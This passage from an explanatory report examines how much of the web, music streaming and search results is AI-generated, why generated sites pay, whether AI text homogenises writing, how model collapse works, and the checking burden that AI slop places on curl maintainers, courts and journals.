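| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages with a date after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
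| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly archived English websites | Mid-2025 | 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles | Early 2026 | 50% |

Much of the disagreement comes from mixing up existing pages with new ones. The web still contains many pages that people wrote before ChatGPT existed, and these lower any average across all pages. Pew's two figures are consistent if about 29 of every 100 pages date from after ChatGPT's release, since 35% of 29 is about 10. This check is rough because only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, and those pages are not a random subset.

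Dolezal and colleagues studied new websites, which might belong to a restaurant or a school, while Graphite counted only new articles and lists, which are easy to generate in bulk. Timing does not explain the gap between their results, because Graphite's figure had already reached 49.6% in early 2025. Detector error probably doesn't either, since correcting for Graphite's own error rates, all below 2% on average, lowers its figure only from 49.9% to about 49.6%. However, Graphite tested how many generated articles its detectors missed on articles it had made from simple prompts, and generated drafts that people have edited may be harder to detect.

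The gap between Pew's 10% and the 33% that Visokay and colleagues estimate for English is harder to explain, because both teams sampled the same archive and used the same detector. One reason is that Visokay and colleagues excluded pages with little main text, and only 58% of the archive's captures had enough to be included. If the same share of English pages had enough text and the excluded pages contain no AI text, their 33% becomes about 19% of all English pages.

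Pew also reported the raw share of pages flagged, without correcting for detector errors. Its detector flagged only about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, which implies a stricter setting that would miss more generated text. If the detector caught 72% of generated pages, the correction raises Pew's 10% to about 13%. These two adjustments bring the estimates much closer, to 13% and 19%. Pew ran its detector on all of a page's text, including whatever surrounds the main article, which may account for some of the remaining difference. Visokay and colleagues calculate that their detector would flag 13% to 19% of all English captures without text extraction. They describe this range as bracketing Pew's result, but Pew's 10% lies below it, so part of the difference remains unexplained.

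The generated share of all pages can keep growing even though Graphite finds that the share of new articles mainly written by AI has stayed near 50% since early 2025. If half of new pages are generated, the overall share will rise towards half as new pages accumulate. It should also rise faster than it did in 2023, when the generated share of new articles was still climbing. But this probably can't account for a near doubling in the speed of growth across all pages. Faster growth in pages that Graphite doesn't count, such as business pages, or errors in either study could explain the remainder.

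Changes in wording, which can be measured without an AI detector, support the finding that AI use has risen. Bestvater and colleagues found that em dashes were about twice as frequent on recent pages as in 2023, and that the use of words such as "delve" and "testament" had more than doubled. Neither measure assesses quality. In most of these studies, a page of invented medical advice and a page whose grammar a doctor corrected with AI both count as AI-edited.

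### Where generated text is most common

Visokay and colleagues divided websites into six tiers using PageRank, a score that is higher for sites that many well-linked sites link to. AI text appeared on an estimated 11.6% of pages in the top tier, which includes Wikimedia, the European Union and the *Financial Times*, and on 27.5% in the bottom tier. The two lowest tiers, which consist largely of the sites of small businesses, local organisations and individuals, account for about 70% of pages and 79% of the increase in AI text since late 2021.

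The estimated share of generated content also varies by type of institution, from 29.5% for .com pages to 14.6% for .org and about 6% for .edu and .gov. Most of these differences remain after adjusting for language, page length and links. The estimate for pages with no English is 17%, but it is less reliable because the detector performs poorly on them.

American newspapers used less AI than the web as a whole in 2025. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit by Russell and colleagues of 186,000 articles that 1,500 newspapers published that summer. About 9% showed signs of AI use, mostly in small local outlets. That figure includes any detectable use, so the share written entirely by AI may be smaller.

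### How a generated site makes money

In *DeGenTWeb*, He and Govindan (2026) looked for websites on which most of the informational text is generated. Judging a whole site is more reliable than judging one page because a detector's occasional mistakes matter less across many pages. Their system scores 15 pages per site with the detector Binoculars and classifies the site from the spread of the scores. It wrongly flagged about 0.12% of human-written sites from 2014 and missed about 2% of the generated sites that the researchers made for testing.

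Of 117,069 sites archived between 2020 and July 2026, 7.3% were mainly AI-generated. The share rose from 2.0% among sites first archived in late 2022 to 25.0% among those from early 2025, but was 20.9% for early 2026. This fall is probably due to He and Govindan's detector missing more generated sites. The detector recognised none of the 67 new sites they made with the website builder Wix in September 2026, and none of their test sites made with GPT-6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5. The real share for 2026 is therefore likely to be higher.

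Some of these sites used to have human authors. Among 34,172 sites with enough pages from before and after ChatGPT's release to compare, 14% showed a marked shift towards AI-like text, compared with about 1% when the researchers shuffled the dates. Other sites took over abandoned web addresses. CGS.org, for example, once belonged to a nonprofit, the Center for Governmental Studies, and later hosted generic posts on subjects from weather to tattoos.

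The main attraction of generated content is its low cost. Graphite says that companies pay hundreds of dollars for people to write content. On a budget of $300, He and Govindan replaced the main text on every sampled page of 1,172 sites. At about 15 pages per site, that is less than 2 cents a page. If advertising brings in $10 per thousand visits, a $200 article needs 20,000 visits to pay for itself, while a 2-cent page needs two. At that cost, a publisher can cover subjects that hardly anyone searches for and can afford to have most pages fail.

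One operator appears to do this. The researchers He and Govindan found 18 sites that share one account with AdSense, Google's advertising programme for publishers, so the same payee collects the advertising income from all of them. Each site covers one narrow subject, such as eggs, and credits every article to one fictitious author with a generated portrait. The sites have between 8,358 and 26,316 posts each, and more than 290,000 in total. Generating that many posts at 2 cents each would cost about $6,000, compared with $58 million for posts at $200 each. The operator's income is unknown, but at the advertising rate above, two visits per post would cover the cost of the text.

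Generated sites can also earn money from paid links. Another group of 32 nearly identical sites carries no ads but links to sites in SAPE, a Russian network whose customers pay for links to raise their search rankings. Visitors hardly matter to such a business because the links are meant for search engines. Many generated sites belong to ordinary firms, such as plumbers and clinics, that want customers to find them and book an appointment. The text on these sites may be dull without being deceptive.

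In the Common Crawl sample, 79.6% of mainly AI-generated sites had a clear financial motive, compared with 59.9% of other sites. The AI-generated sites were less likely to offer subscriptions or donation links (3.1% compared with 8.6%), which fits a business that depends more on single visits than on loyal readers. Dolezal and colleagues likewise attribute the growth of AI text mainly to economic incentives rather than coordinated influence campaigns.

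Makers of short videos face a similar calculation, but platforms often pay them directly, as TikTok does based on views. These payments favour clips that hold attention, whereas the owner of a page found through search earns something even if the visitor leaves disappointed.

### Music that few people hear

The streaming service Deezer publishes figures for both uploads and plays, which allows an unusually clear comparison of supply and exposure. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, cites Deezer's April 2025 estimate that it received about 20,000 AI-generated tracks a day, 18% of all uploads. A year later Deezer was receiving nearly 75,000 a day, or 44%. By October 2026 the number was about 90,000, according to Chris (2026), in *Deezer*.

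Yet generated music accounts for only 1% to 3% of plays. Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud* reports that up to 85% of those plays were fraudulent in 2025, compared with 8% of plays across the whole catalogue. If these figures hold, genuine plays of generated music could make up as little as 0.15% to 0.45% of all plays.

Fraud pays because streaming services divide a limited pool of money according to plays. If bots produce 1% of the plays and nobody notices, their owner can take roughly 1% of the pool from other musicians. Because tracks can be generated cheaply, the owner can spread the plays over so many that no single track gets a suspicious number. Music In Africa's *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer* reports the company's view that fraud is the main motive for most of these uploads. But on the figures above, generated tracks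 account for only a tenth to a third of Deezer's fraudulent plays.

The real number of generated tracks may be higher than Deezer's count, because its detector can recognise songs only from certain tools, as its team acknowledged in a published report, according to NPR. Deezer also sells its detection technology, which gives it an interest in the problem seeming serious. Generated tracks get a low share of plays partly because Deezer removes them from recommendations. Listeners are probably not avoiding them by ear, since 97% of people in a survey for Deezer failed to tell generated songs from a human-made one in a blind test of three. People might play many more generated tracks on a service that recommended them freely.

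### Who sees generated content

Links give a first indication of how much AI text people see on the web. PageRank can be read as the share of time that someone following links at random would spend on each site. A rough calculation from Visokay and colleagues' figures suggests that this person would spend 16% to 21% of their time on pages with AI text, compared with 24% if every page counted equally. The difference is modest because there are so many obscure sites. However, real readers don't follow links at random, and many find pages through search.

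Between February and August 2025, He and Govindan searched Bing for 10,000 how-to questions taken from wikiHow article titles. For 43.8% of the questions, at least one of the first ten results led to a mainly AI-generated site. A person who clicked only one result would still usually reach a site that wasn't mainly generated. If each result independently had a 5.6% chance of leading to a mainly generated site, 44% of ten-result pages would contain at least one.

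Bing ranked these sites only slightly lower than others, at a median position of 12 compared with 11. Of the 59,046 sites in the results, the system could classify only 18,169, of which 13.6% were mainly AI-generated. How-to questions may also attract more AI-generated pages than searches for a bank or a newspaper.

Graphite reports a more reassuring result, that generated articles largely do not appear in Google or ChatGPT. This is compatible with the previous finding, since the two concern different search engines and one counts articles while the other counts sites. If half of new articles are generated but only a small minority of search results are, search engines are filtering out many generated articles, either deliberately or because those articles attract few links. The Star's *AI-generated writing was taking over the Internet. But then something unexpected happened* (2026) suggests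 that poor performance in search may explain the plateau in new generated articles. Graphite sells advice on how to rank well, so independent replication would be useful.

Chatbots that search the web are a newer way for AI-generated pages to reach readers. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked four chatbots 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, then ran Pangram, an AI-text detector, on the pages the chatbots cited. Pangram classified about 16% of the 19,154 sources they could read as AI-generated. Copilot had the highest rate, at 27.8% of its citations, followed by Gemini at 14.7%, Perplexity at 9.4% and ChatGPT at 7.3%.

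The true shares may be higher, since Pangram missed 31% of articles from sites that journalists had identified as publishing slop. But a generated page can be accurate, and a citation doesn't show how much the page influenced the answer. The generated sources were mostly obscure. The 25 websites the chatbots cited most, including Wikipedia and several government sites, supplied almost a quarter of all citations but only 2.9% of the generated sources.

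A reader may find it harder to avoid a generated source in a chatbot's answer than in a list of links, because the chatbot merges several pages into one response. A claim from an anonymous site can appear beside one from a health agency in the same confident tone. Allaham and Diakopoulos mention two developments that could make this worse. Companies publish generated lists of the "best" products that rank their own first, hoping that chatbots will repeat them. Reputable news sites are also more likely than misinformation sites to block the programs that collect pages for AI systems, which leaves those systems with a poorer selection of pages.

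Exposure in social media feeds is much harder to estimate. Common Crawl leaves out content inside apps or behind logins, and each user sees a different feed. Video detectors also fail on videos from many of the newest generators, so researchers can't simply repeat the text studies on a sample of clips. View counts for individual hits, such as the cat melodrama, don't show what share of short videos is generated or what share of viewing time goes to generated ones.

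### What platforms have done about payment and ranking

Deezer restricts generated music more than the other services discussed here. It labels generated tracks and keeps them out of both its algorithmic recommendations and its editors' selections. It has excluded more than 42 million tracks so far, according to *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). Before the end of 2026, it also plans to add a switch that lets users remove generated music from their search results. Deezer has stopped storing high-resolution copies of these tracks, which saves money on files that few people play (Deezer, 2026).

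Deezer (2026) excludes fraudulent plays from its royalty calculations, so a generated song with real listeners can presumably still earn money. This seems sensible, since fraud takes money from other musicians whether or not AI made the track. Removing generated tracks from recommendations is more contentious because it also affects musicians who use AI to make songs that people like.

The YouTube and Meta policies described earlier cover whether a generated post carries a label, not how many posts someone uploads. They may reduce deception but give people little reason to produce less. Someone who uploads a hundred labelled robot battles a day can comply fully and still compete for the same views and payments.

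Advertising networks could cut off much of the income from generated websites, and some already have stricter standards than others. He and Govindan found AdSense on 16.9% of mainly generated sites and 12.1% of other sites. Four networks that are more selective, or that use auctions to get publishers higher prices, appeared on 3.7% of mainly generated sites and 6.3% of other sites. The operator with 290,000 posts was paid for all 18 sites through one account and published more than 8,000 articles about eggs, which few human authors could write. A network might act on signs like these without having to judge each page.

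## Does generated text make the web less accurate or less varied?

Dolezal and colleagues estimated that 35% of new websites in mid-2025 contained AI text, and tested six common fears about its effects. As AI text spread, new websites became more alike in meaning and more positive in tone. The researchers found no reliable change in the other four tests, but their test of factual accuracy was too small to be strong evidence that accuracy hasn't declined.

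### Six fears about AI text

The study used 33 monthly samples of newly archived English websites, from August 2022 to May 2025. For each month, the researchers calculated how much of the text was AI-generated or AI-assisted, along with one measure for each fear. They then calculated how strongly each measure correlated with the amount of AI text, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relationship. They also surveyed 853 American adults, about 300 of whom rated each statement.

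| Fear | Monthly measure | Correlation with AI text | Respondents who agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The range of ideas and viewpoints is shrinking | Average similarity in meaning between websites | 0.47 | 60.9% |
| Factual errors are becoming more common | Share of checked claims that evidence contradicts | −0.19 | most |
| Writing is becoming artificially cheerful | Share of websites that software rates as positive | 0.56 | 72.0% |
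| Articles link less to outside sources | Links per 1,000 words | −0.12 | 69.9% |
| Text is getting longer but conveying less | How far software can compress the text | −0.02 | 60.7% |
| Individual writing styles are disappearing | Overlap in three-character sequences | 0.24 | 83.0% |

The published shares for the statement about factual errors add up to 110%, so the table gives no percentage for it.

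With 33 monthly points, a correlation must be at least about 0.34 in either direction to be statistically significant, so only the results for meaning and tone qualify. Running six tests raises the chance of a false positive, but both results remain significant after a standard correction.

Most respondents agreed with all six statements. Agreement was highest on the statement that individual styles are disappearing, for which the study found no significant effect. Among respondents who took a side, 88.3% of those who rarely use AI agreed with the statements, compared with 76.2% of regular users. The public could still be right. People were presumably thinking of the search results and social media posts they see, whereas the study sampled new websites, many of which may have hardly any readers. The study could also have missed a real effect.

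### How much could the accuracy test detect?

To measure accuracy, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini extract up to five checkable claims, such as dates and statistics, from each website. Fifty people then looked for evidence on the claims, each covering five articles. Because some people checked the same claims, they covered fewer than 250 articles in total, or at most seven or eight a month.

If 5% of claims on human-written sites and 10% on AI sites were false, the overall error rate would rise only from 5% to 6.75% as the AI share of new sites rose from zero to 35%. With about 38 claims a month, chance alone would typically shift the monthly error rate by almost four percentage points. The expected correlation between AI share and error rate would be only about 0.13, far too small for this study to detect reliably. Even if AI sites had four times the error rate of human ones, the expected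 correlation would be about 0.33.

The observed correlation is −0.19, with a margin of error from roughly −0.50 to 0.16. On these assumptions, that is evidence against a fourfold error rate but does not rule out a doubled one. An average over all subjects could also hide an increase in false health advice, where errors matter most. The measure counts only claims that evidence contradicts, so an invented detail about an obscure local firm will not count as an error if a checker finds no evidence either way.

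Comparing AI sites directly with human ones would be more sensitive than comparing one month with another. About 435 independent claims from each kind of site would give an 80% chance of detecting the doubled error rate. Dolezal and colleagues report direct comparisons for meaning and tone, but not for accuracy.

The result for style is also inconclusive, because a correlation of 0.24 over 33 months is compatible with a true value from about −0.11 to 0.54. Counting shared three-character sequences is also a crude way to measure style, since two pages about plumbing will share many of them even if they are written in different styles. The correlations for links and padding are closer to zero, but their margins of error are about as wide.

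### Are websites becoming more alike?

The researchers compared meanings with an encoder, a program that converts texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. Two texts score 1 if their lists point in the same direction and about 0 if they are unrelated. Pairs of AI sites averaged 0.0701 and pairs of human sites 0.0526. The AI figure is 33% higher, but both are close to zero, so two AI sites chosen at random still have little in common.

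Average similarity across the whole web would rise by less than 33%. If 35% of sites contain AI text, both sites contain it in only about 12% of pairs. If a mixed pair is no more alike than two human-written sites, the average would rise by about 4%.

More similar websites also don't necessarily express fewer viewpoints. AI text is most common on the sites of small businesses, and sites for the same trade, such as plumbing, resemble each other whoever writes them. Business sites also tend to sound cheerful, which may explain part of the shift in tone. AI sites had an average positive score of 0.70, compared with 0.34 for human sites, but that comparison doesn't separate the effect of AI from the effect of the type of site. The monthly correlations have a similar weakness, because AI text increased over almost the whole period and would correlate with anything else that changed steadily.

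Similarity scores can also reflect differences in text length. Fengming Liu had earlier found that conservatives' comments in a Reddit forum became more alike after ChatGPT's release, while progressives' comments in another forum changed much less. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, traced most of this difference to the length of the comments. When they cut the same 20,000 comments to different lengths, average similarity rose from 0.904 at ten words to 0.968 at 150, an increase eight times the original effect. They also replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, which removed any real trend in opinion but still reproduced 81% of the difference between the groups. Liu withdrew the original finding in *Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization on Reddit Was a Text-Length Artifact* (2026).

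The websites study by Dolezal and colleagues may not have this problem, because it used an encoder, MiniLM, that the cutting experiment didn't test. Of the three encoders the experiment did test, mpnet barely responded to length and the other two responded strongly. Repeating the random-replacement check on the study's websites would show how much of the 0.47 depends on length.

Controlled studies provide firmer evidence that AI help makes people's writing more alike. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) summarises several. Padmakumar and He found that writing with a language model reduced the diversity of argumentative essays across authors. Doshi and Hauser found that ideas from a model made individual stories better but more similar to one another. For example, if a model offers a hundred writers the same good plot twist, each story may improve, but readers lose the variety of twists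 the writers would have thought of themselves.

Writing may also become less varied when people use AI only to polish their prose. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) found that traces of authors' native languages in research abstracts have weakened since language models came into use. When the researchers had a model rewrite whole abstracts, the traces weakened much further. They regard this as an upper limit on the effect, since many authors use AI selectively or not at all. Authors who struggled to publish in a second language may welcome some of this loss.

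### How model collapse works

Developers train language models on web text. If that text becomes less varied, future models may produce text that is even less varied, some of which would return to the web. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes two stages of this process. In early model collapse, a model loses information about rare material in the original data. In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to that data and often has much less variety.

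In a simple version, the original data follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of 1. We draw n values, fit a new normal distribution to them, draw n values from that distribution, and discard the old ones. Each fitted curve represents a model, and each new set of values represents the text that model produces.

The fitted variance tends to be slightly too small, because the mean of a sample lies closer to the sampled values than the true mean does. If the fit uses the average squared distance from the sample mean, the expected variance after k rounds is

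expected variance = ((n − 1) / n)^k

With 100 values per round, it shrinks by 1% each time. After 100 rounds it is 37% of the original, and after 500 it is less than 1%.

A standard correction, dividing by n − 1 instead of n, keeps the expected variance at 1. Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still falls to zero in the long run, because random gains and losses multiply. For example, if variance rises by 50% in one round and falls by 50% in the next, it ends at 75% of where it started. The average stays at 1 because the variance grows very large in a few sequences of models, while it shrinks in nearly all the others.

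Rare items disappear first. If a word appears once in a large collection, and a model generates a new collection of the same size by drawing words at the same frequencies, there is a 37% chance the word will be missing. Later models cannot recover a missing word. After ten rounds, a word that originally appeared once has about a 16% chance of surviving, while one that appeared 100 times is almost certain to survive.

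This kind of collapse is slow when there is a lot of data. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows that with n values per round, the spread of the normal distribution falls to nearly zero after roughly n rounds. With a billion values per round, that would take about a billion generations of models. But real models also make mistakes that more data may not fix, such as failing to represent a complicated pattern, and those could accumulate sooner.

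Shumailov and colleagues took OPT-125m, a language model that is tiny by current standards, and trained it further on Wikipedia text. They had it generate a replacement dataset, trained the next version on that, and repeated the process. Later versions predicted real text less well and sometimes produced sentences that the first version would almost never have written. When they kept a random 10% of the original data in each round, performance fell only slightly.

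### Why keeping the original data matters

Releasing a new model doesn't remove older text from the web, so Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the training data in each round with adding generated data to everything already collected. They worked out the difference exactly for linear regression, which predicts an outcome as a weighted sum of inputs.

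Let E be the first model's error. When each dataset replaces the last, every round adds another E, so after n rounds the error is E × n. When data accumulate, the batch added in round i makes up only 1/i of the total at that point. Its random noise therefore moves the model only 1/i as far, and adds 1/i² as much to the squared error:

error after n rounds = E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

However many rounds there are, this sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

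| Rounds | Error when data are replaced | Error when data accumulate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × E | 1 × E |
| 5 | 5 × E | 1.46 × E |
| 10 | 10 × E | 1.55 × E |
| 100 | 100 × E | 1.63 × E |

The researchers found a similar contrast in small language models trained on simple children's stories. Replacing the stories with generated text in each round made the models worse, but adding generated text to them did not. The larger amount of data explained only part of this difference. When the researchers used just as much generated text but left out the original stories, the models still got worse, though more slowly. However, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories, so the experiment shows the value of keeping a good fixed dataset, not of human writing in particular.

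Even with accumulation, error rose slowly and variety declined in an experiment with images of faces. The generated faces still differed in major features such as gender, but details such as glasses and accessories seemed to disappear.

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) concludes, more pessimistically, that collapse generally persists when developers mix real and synthetic data unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. Much of the disagreement is about definitions. In *Position* (2025), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. Some researchers count any increase in error compared with training on real data alone, while others count only error that grows without limit. A model whose error rises to 1.64 times its starting level and stays there has collapsed by the first definition but not by the second.

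Some of the disagreement is mathematical. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulating data prevents collapse in sufficiently well-behaved models, but also that some models collapse severely even when all the original data remain. Keeping old data is therefore a good precaution, but it does not guarantee that every kind of model will avoid collapse.

### What happens in real training

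Developers do keep old data. The open language model *Olmo 3* (2025) drew on 104 snapshots of the web from 2013 to late 2024, so its training data included many pages from before ChatGPT. But developers cannot enlarge their training sets forever. Schaeffer and colleagues think it is more realistic to assume that data will accumulate but each new model will train on only a sample. In simulations of that case, error appears to level off, although when they wrote, nobody had proved that it must.

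Filters remove only some bad pages. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) searched more than 443 million documents in FineWeb, a widely available training dataset, for output from Nepenthes, a tool that traps web crawlers in a maze of nonsense pages, and found one page. FineWeb's language filter had rated it as English with 98.5% confidence, even though it contained phrases such as "the Red Sox against the Dutch, was largely outside". One page would have no noticeable effect on a model. But if a filter accepts obvious nonsense because it resembles English, it probably won't catch a fluent article with invented facts.

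Developers also generate training text on purpose, often with good results. For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. With large training sets, models trained on one third AI-rephrased web text and two thirds ordinary web text reached the same accuracy five to ten times faster than models trained on ordinary text alone. Models trained only on textbook-style material that a model had written from scratch did notably worse than those trained on web text, and some mixtures containing it showed patterns that theories of model collapse predict.

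More recent work supports using even larger shares of synthetic text. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) found improvements at every synthetic share from 10% to 90%, with the best results between 60% and 80%. It also found that original web text remained essential for common sense and linguistic variety. *It's All Training* (2026) found that a small model trained entirely on synthetic text outperformed the same model trained on web data. But the synthetic text was based on 50,000 Wikipedia articles, so much of its information still came from human writers.

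These results make it hard to argue that AI text inherently harms models trained on it. They do not show that slop is harmless, because the developers chose the source material, designed the prompts and often filtered the output. A crawler that collects a generated page about eggs has none of those safeguards. Kang and colleagues also tested only one round of training on synthetic data, so their results do not show what would happen over many rounds.

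Schaeffer and colleagues expect generated web text to make future models lose some rare material, but not to make them useless. They cannot predict how much will be lost or how quickly, and they warn that minority groups may suffer most. A developer who checks only average performance could miss the loss. Suppose 1% of test material is in a rare dialect. If a new model makes twice as many errors on the dialect but 2% fewer on everything else, its average error will fall by about 1%, and only a separate test on the dialect would reveal the problem.

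## What does low-quality generated work cost the people who must check it?

Judges, journal reviewers and software maintainers have to read what strangers send them and decide whether it is right. Language models have made these submissions much faster to write but not nearly as much faster to check, so careless senders can use up a lot of skilled people's time.

### Why cheap writing makes checking expensive

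Suppose a software project pays $500 for each report of a genuine security flaw. Writing a report by hand takes four hours, and the writer values their time at $25 an hour, so each attempt costs $100 and is worth making only if the chance of success is above 20%. A chatbot cuts the writing time to two minutes, or about 83 cents, so the writer now gains on average from any report with better than a 1 in 600 chance of success. The chatbot doesn't save the reviewers any time. If two of them each spend half an hour on a report, every two-minute submission adds an hour to their combined workload.

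| | By hand | With a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Time to write one report | 4 hours | 2 minutes |
| Lowest chance of success that justifies sending it | 20% | 0.17% |
| Reports one person can write in an eight-hour day | 2 | 240 |
| Reviewers' time needed to check them | 2 hours | 240 hours |

In a day, one careless person could therefore create six weeks of full-time work for reviewers. Reviewers also lose a useful clue, because a long, fluent report no longer suggests that its author worked hard on the problem.

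The project could discourage bad reports by cutting the reward or requiring a deposit. A $50 deposit, returned if the flaw is genuine, would raise the break-even chance to about 9%. But some honest researchers would stop looking for flaws without the reward, and someone who cannot spare $50 might never report a real one.

### Bug reports to curl

The open-source data-transfer program curl had a bug bounty, a scheme that pays people for reporting security flaws. In *Don't Insert Crazy! On cURL and AI Slop*, its lead maintainer, Stenberg, describes reports that named functions that did not exist or treated ordinary programming commands as flaws. Before the bounty closed, fewer than one report in twenty was useful. Many reports were long and elaborate, so the maintainers needed more time to reject them.

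Stenberg tried several milder measures first, according to the Linux news site LWN. He asked reporters to declare any use of AI on a form, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting to it. Bans failed because a banned user could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little. In January 2026 the project received seven submissions within sixteen hours, according to ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions forced an open source project*. It closed the bounty on 1 February, which ended payments to honest researchers too.

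The junk reports then largely disappeared. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg reports that 15% to 16% of submissions since March have been confirmed vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024, and that many more of the rest now identify ordinary bugs. Almost every report still involves AI. Ending the bounty may have helped, but better models are probably the main reason, because other projects saw the same change. The maintainers of glibc, Vim and Node.js described it in ETN's *New problem*, as did people from 27 other projects in Stenberg's informal poll.

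The reports improved, but the maintainers' workload did not fall, because curl was receiving reports at about twice the 2025 rate. If five of every 100 reports in 2025 were genuine, the project would now receive 200 in the same time, about 31 of them genuine. The maintainers would read six or seven reports per real flaw instead of twenty, but they would have twice as many reports to read and six times as many flaws to fix.

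Reports kept coming after the bounty ended, so the maintainers decided to take a month off from all vulnerability reports, including good ones. *curl summer of bliss* (2026) announced that the project would handle none between 1 July and 3 August. Stenberg later called this possibly the project's best decision in a long while, in *What the bliss taught us* (2026). The maintainers rested, reviewed neglected contributions and improved the documentation. Paying customers kept their support during the break, and no other company bought a support contract out of concern about it.

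The harm to others is harder to see. Anyone who found a real flaw on 1 July had to wait a month to report it, while attackers with the same tools could have found it too. Stenberg thought an attack was unlikely but did not yet know for certain. Other security teams he belongs to had kept accepting reports, and the flood had not really slowed.

A developer of HAProxy, another open-source project, was more hopeful about the extra work. In a comment on Stenberg's April post, the developer said that AI tools were clearing a backlog of bugs, some more than ten years old, and that reports might eventually become rarer. That depends on whether developers can find and fix old flaws faster than they add new ones.

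### False citations in court

When lawyers cite earlier decisions to support their arguments, the opposing side and the court have to look them up. If a chatbot has invented a decision, they may search for a long time before concluding that it does not exist. Judges complain that the problem distracts them from the merits of cases, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025).

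The main count comes from *AI Hallucination Cases*, a list by Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris. It includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged. It leaves out false citations that nobody noticed. The total was 712 in late December 2025. By November 2026 it had risen to 2,334, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

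Charlotin was still saying in April 2026 that the rate was increasing, according to OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026). It now seems to be falling. He logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by 23 November. He attributes the fall mostly to better models and tools, and thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered.

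The fall may shrink as more cases come to light. The database grew by 1,622 cases after late December 2025, but the four quarterly figures add up to only 1,390. If those figures cover the whole database, more than 200 of the added cases date from 2025 or earlier, so the counts for the latest quarters will probably rise too. But more people are using AI to write court documents, so the error rate may have fallen faster than the number of cases. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports signs of AI-assisted drafting in more than a third of the complaints researchers examined from Santa Clara County, California, in 2026, up from almost none in 2022.

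The remaining errors may also be harder to catch. Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026), a legal software vendor's summary of 19 American matters, describes a court-appointed lawyer whose briefs cited only real cases but contained three invented quotations and misstated two rulings. A quick search would have confirmed that the cases existed, but someone had to read the decisions to find the errors.

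American courts have responded mainly with heavier penalties. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for citing invented decisions. In an Oregon case, two lawyers had to pay a total of $110,204. The court charged $500 for each of 15 fake cases and $1,000 for each fabricated quotation, and the remaining $94,704 covered the other side's fees. Awards like this make the people who caused the cost bear some of it. Courts have also suspended lawyers, removed them from cases and, in one case, refused to pay for an appeal.

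These penalties should be little burden to honest lawyers, because they already had a duty to check their citations. They are less suited to people who represent themselves, who have no licence to lose and may have no money for a fine. By Vaquill's October 2026 count of Charlotin's data, self-represented people accounted for about 885 of the American cases and lawyers for about 587. In one 2023 case in Maine, the court dismissed a self-represented person's complaint and ordered them to pay the other side's fees and costs.

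Yet people without lawyers may also gain the most from AI. *Pro Se Automation*, a study of about 4.6 million American federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners, found that the share involving self-represented people rose from a historical level of about 11% to 16.8% in fiscal year 2025. The timing suggests that chatbots contributed, but does not prove it. Judges have to read all the extra cases, some of which will be hopeless and others valid claims that people could not previously afford to bring.

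Screening filings with an AI detector would be a poor way to reduce this work. The Stanford researchers found that one detector flagged between 10% and 98% of the same Santa Clara complaints, depending on its settings. To get a more reliable estimate, they calibrated their detectors on filings that judges had already caught citing invented material. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* reports that detectors disproportionately flag the writing of non-native English speakers. It also cites a study in which paraphrasing cut a detector's accuracy from 70.3% to 4.6%. A court that relied on such a tool could therefore penalise non-native speakers for their own writing while missing chatbot text that had been paraphrased.

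### Invented references in science

Scientific papers have the same problem on a larger scale. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four large archives. It conservatively estimates that 146,932 references in 2025 papers pointed to works that do not exist. The 111 million also include references in papers from other years, so the rate for 2025 must be higher than one in 760.

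That is a small share, but finding it by hand would take a lot of work. The papers averaged about 44 references each, so at two minutes per reference, a reviewer would need almost an hour and a half per paper to confirm that they all exist, without reading any of them. Yin finds that preprint moderation and journal publication catch only a fraction of the errors.

Software could do much of this work, since it can search for a title far faster than a person can. Charlotin has built an automated checker for legal references. Journals could run a similar tool before sending a paper to reviewers, provided that authors could correct its mistakes. Some genuine books and older articles are missing from databases. It is harder to decide whether a real article supports the claim attached to it. A reviewer can ask a language model for help with that, but must then check its answer.

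The invented references are most common in papers by small and early-career teams and in fields that have adopted AI quickly. They also disproportionately credit men and scholars who are already prominent. Harsh penalties would therefore fall most heavily on junior researchers, some of whom may have used AI to improve their English and failed to notice that it had changed a reference. The estimate covers papers only up to 2025, so it doesn't show whether newer models have reduced the problem, as they seem to have done in court.

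### Wikipedia and the workplace

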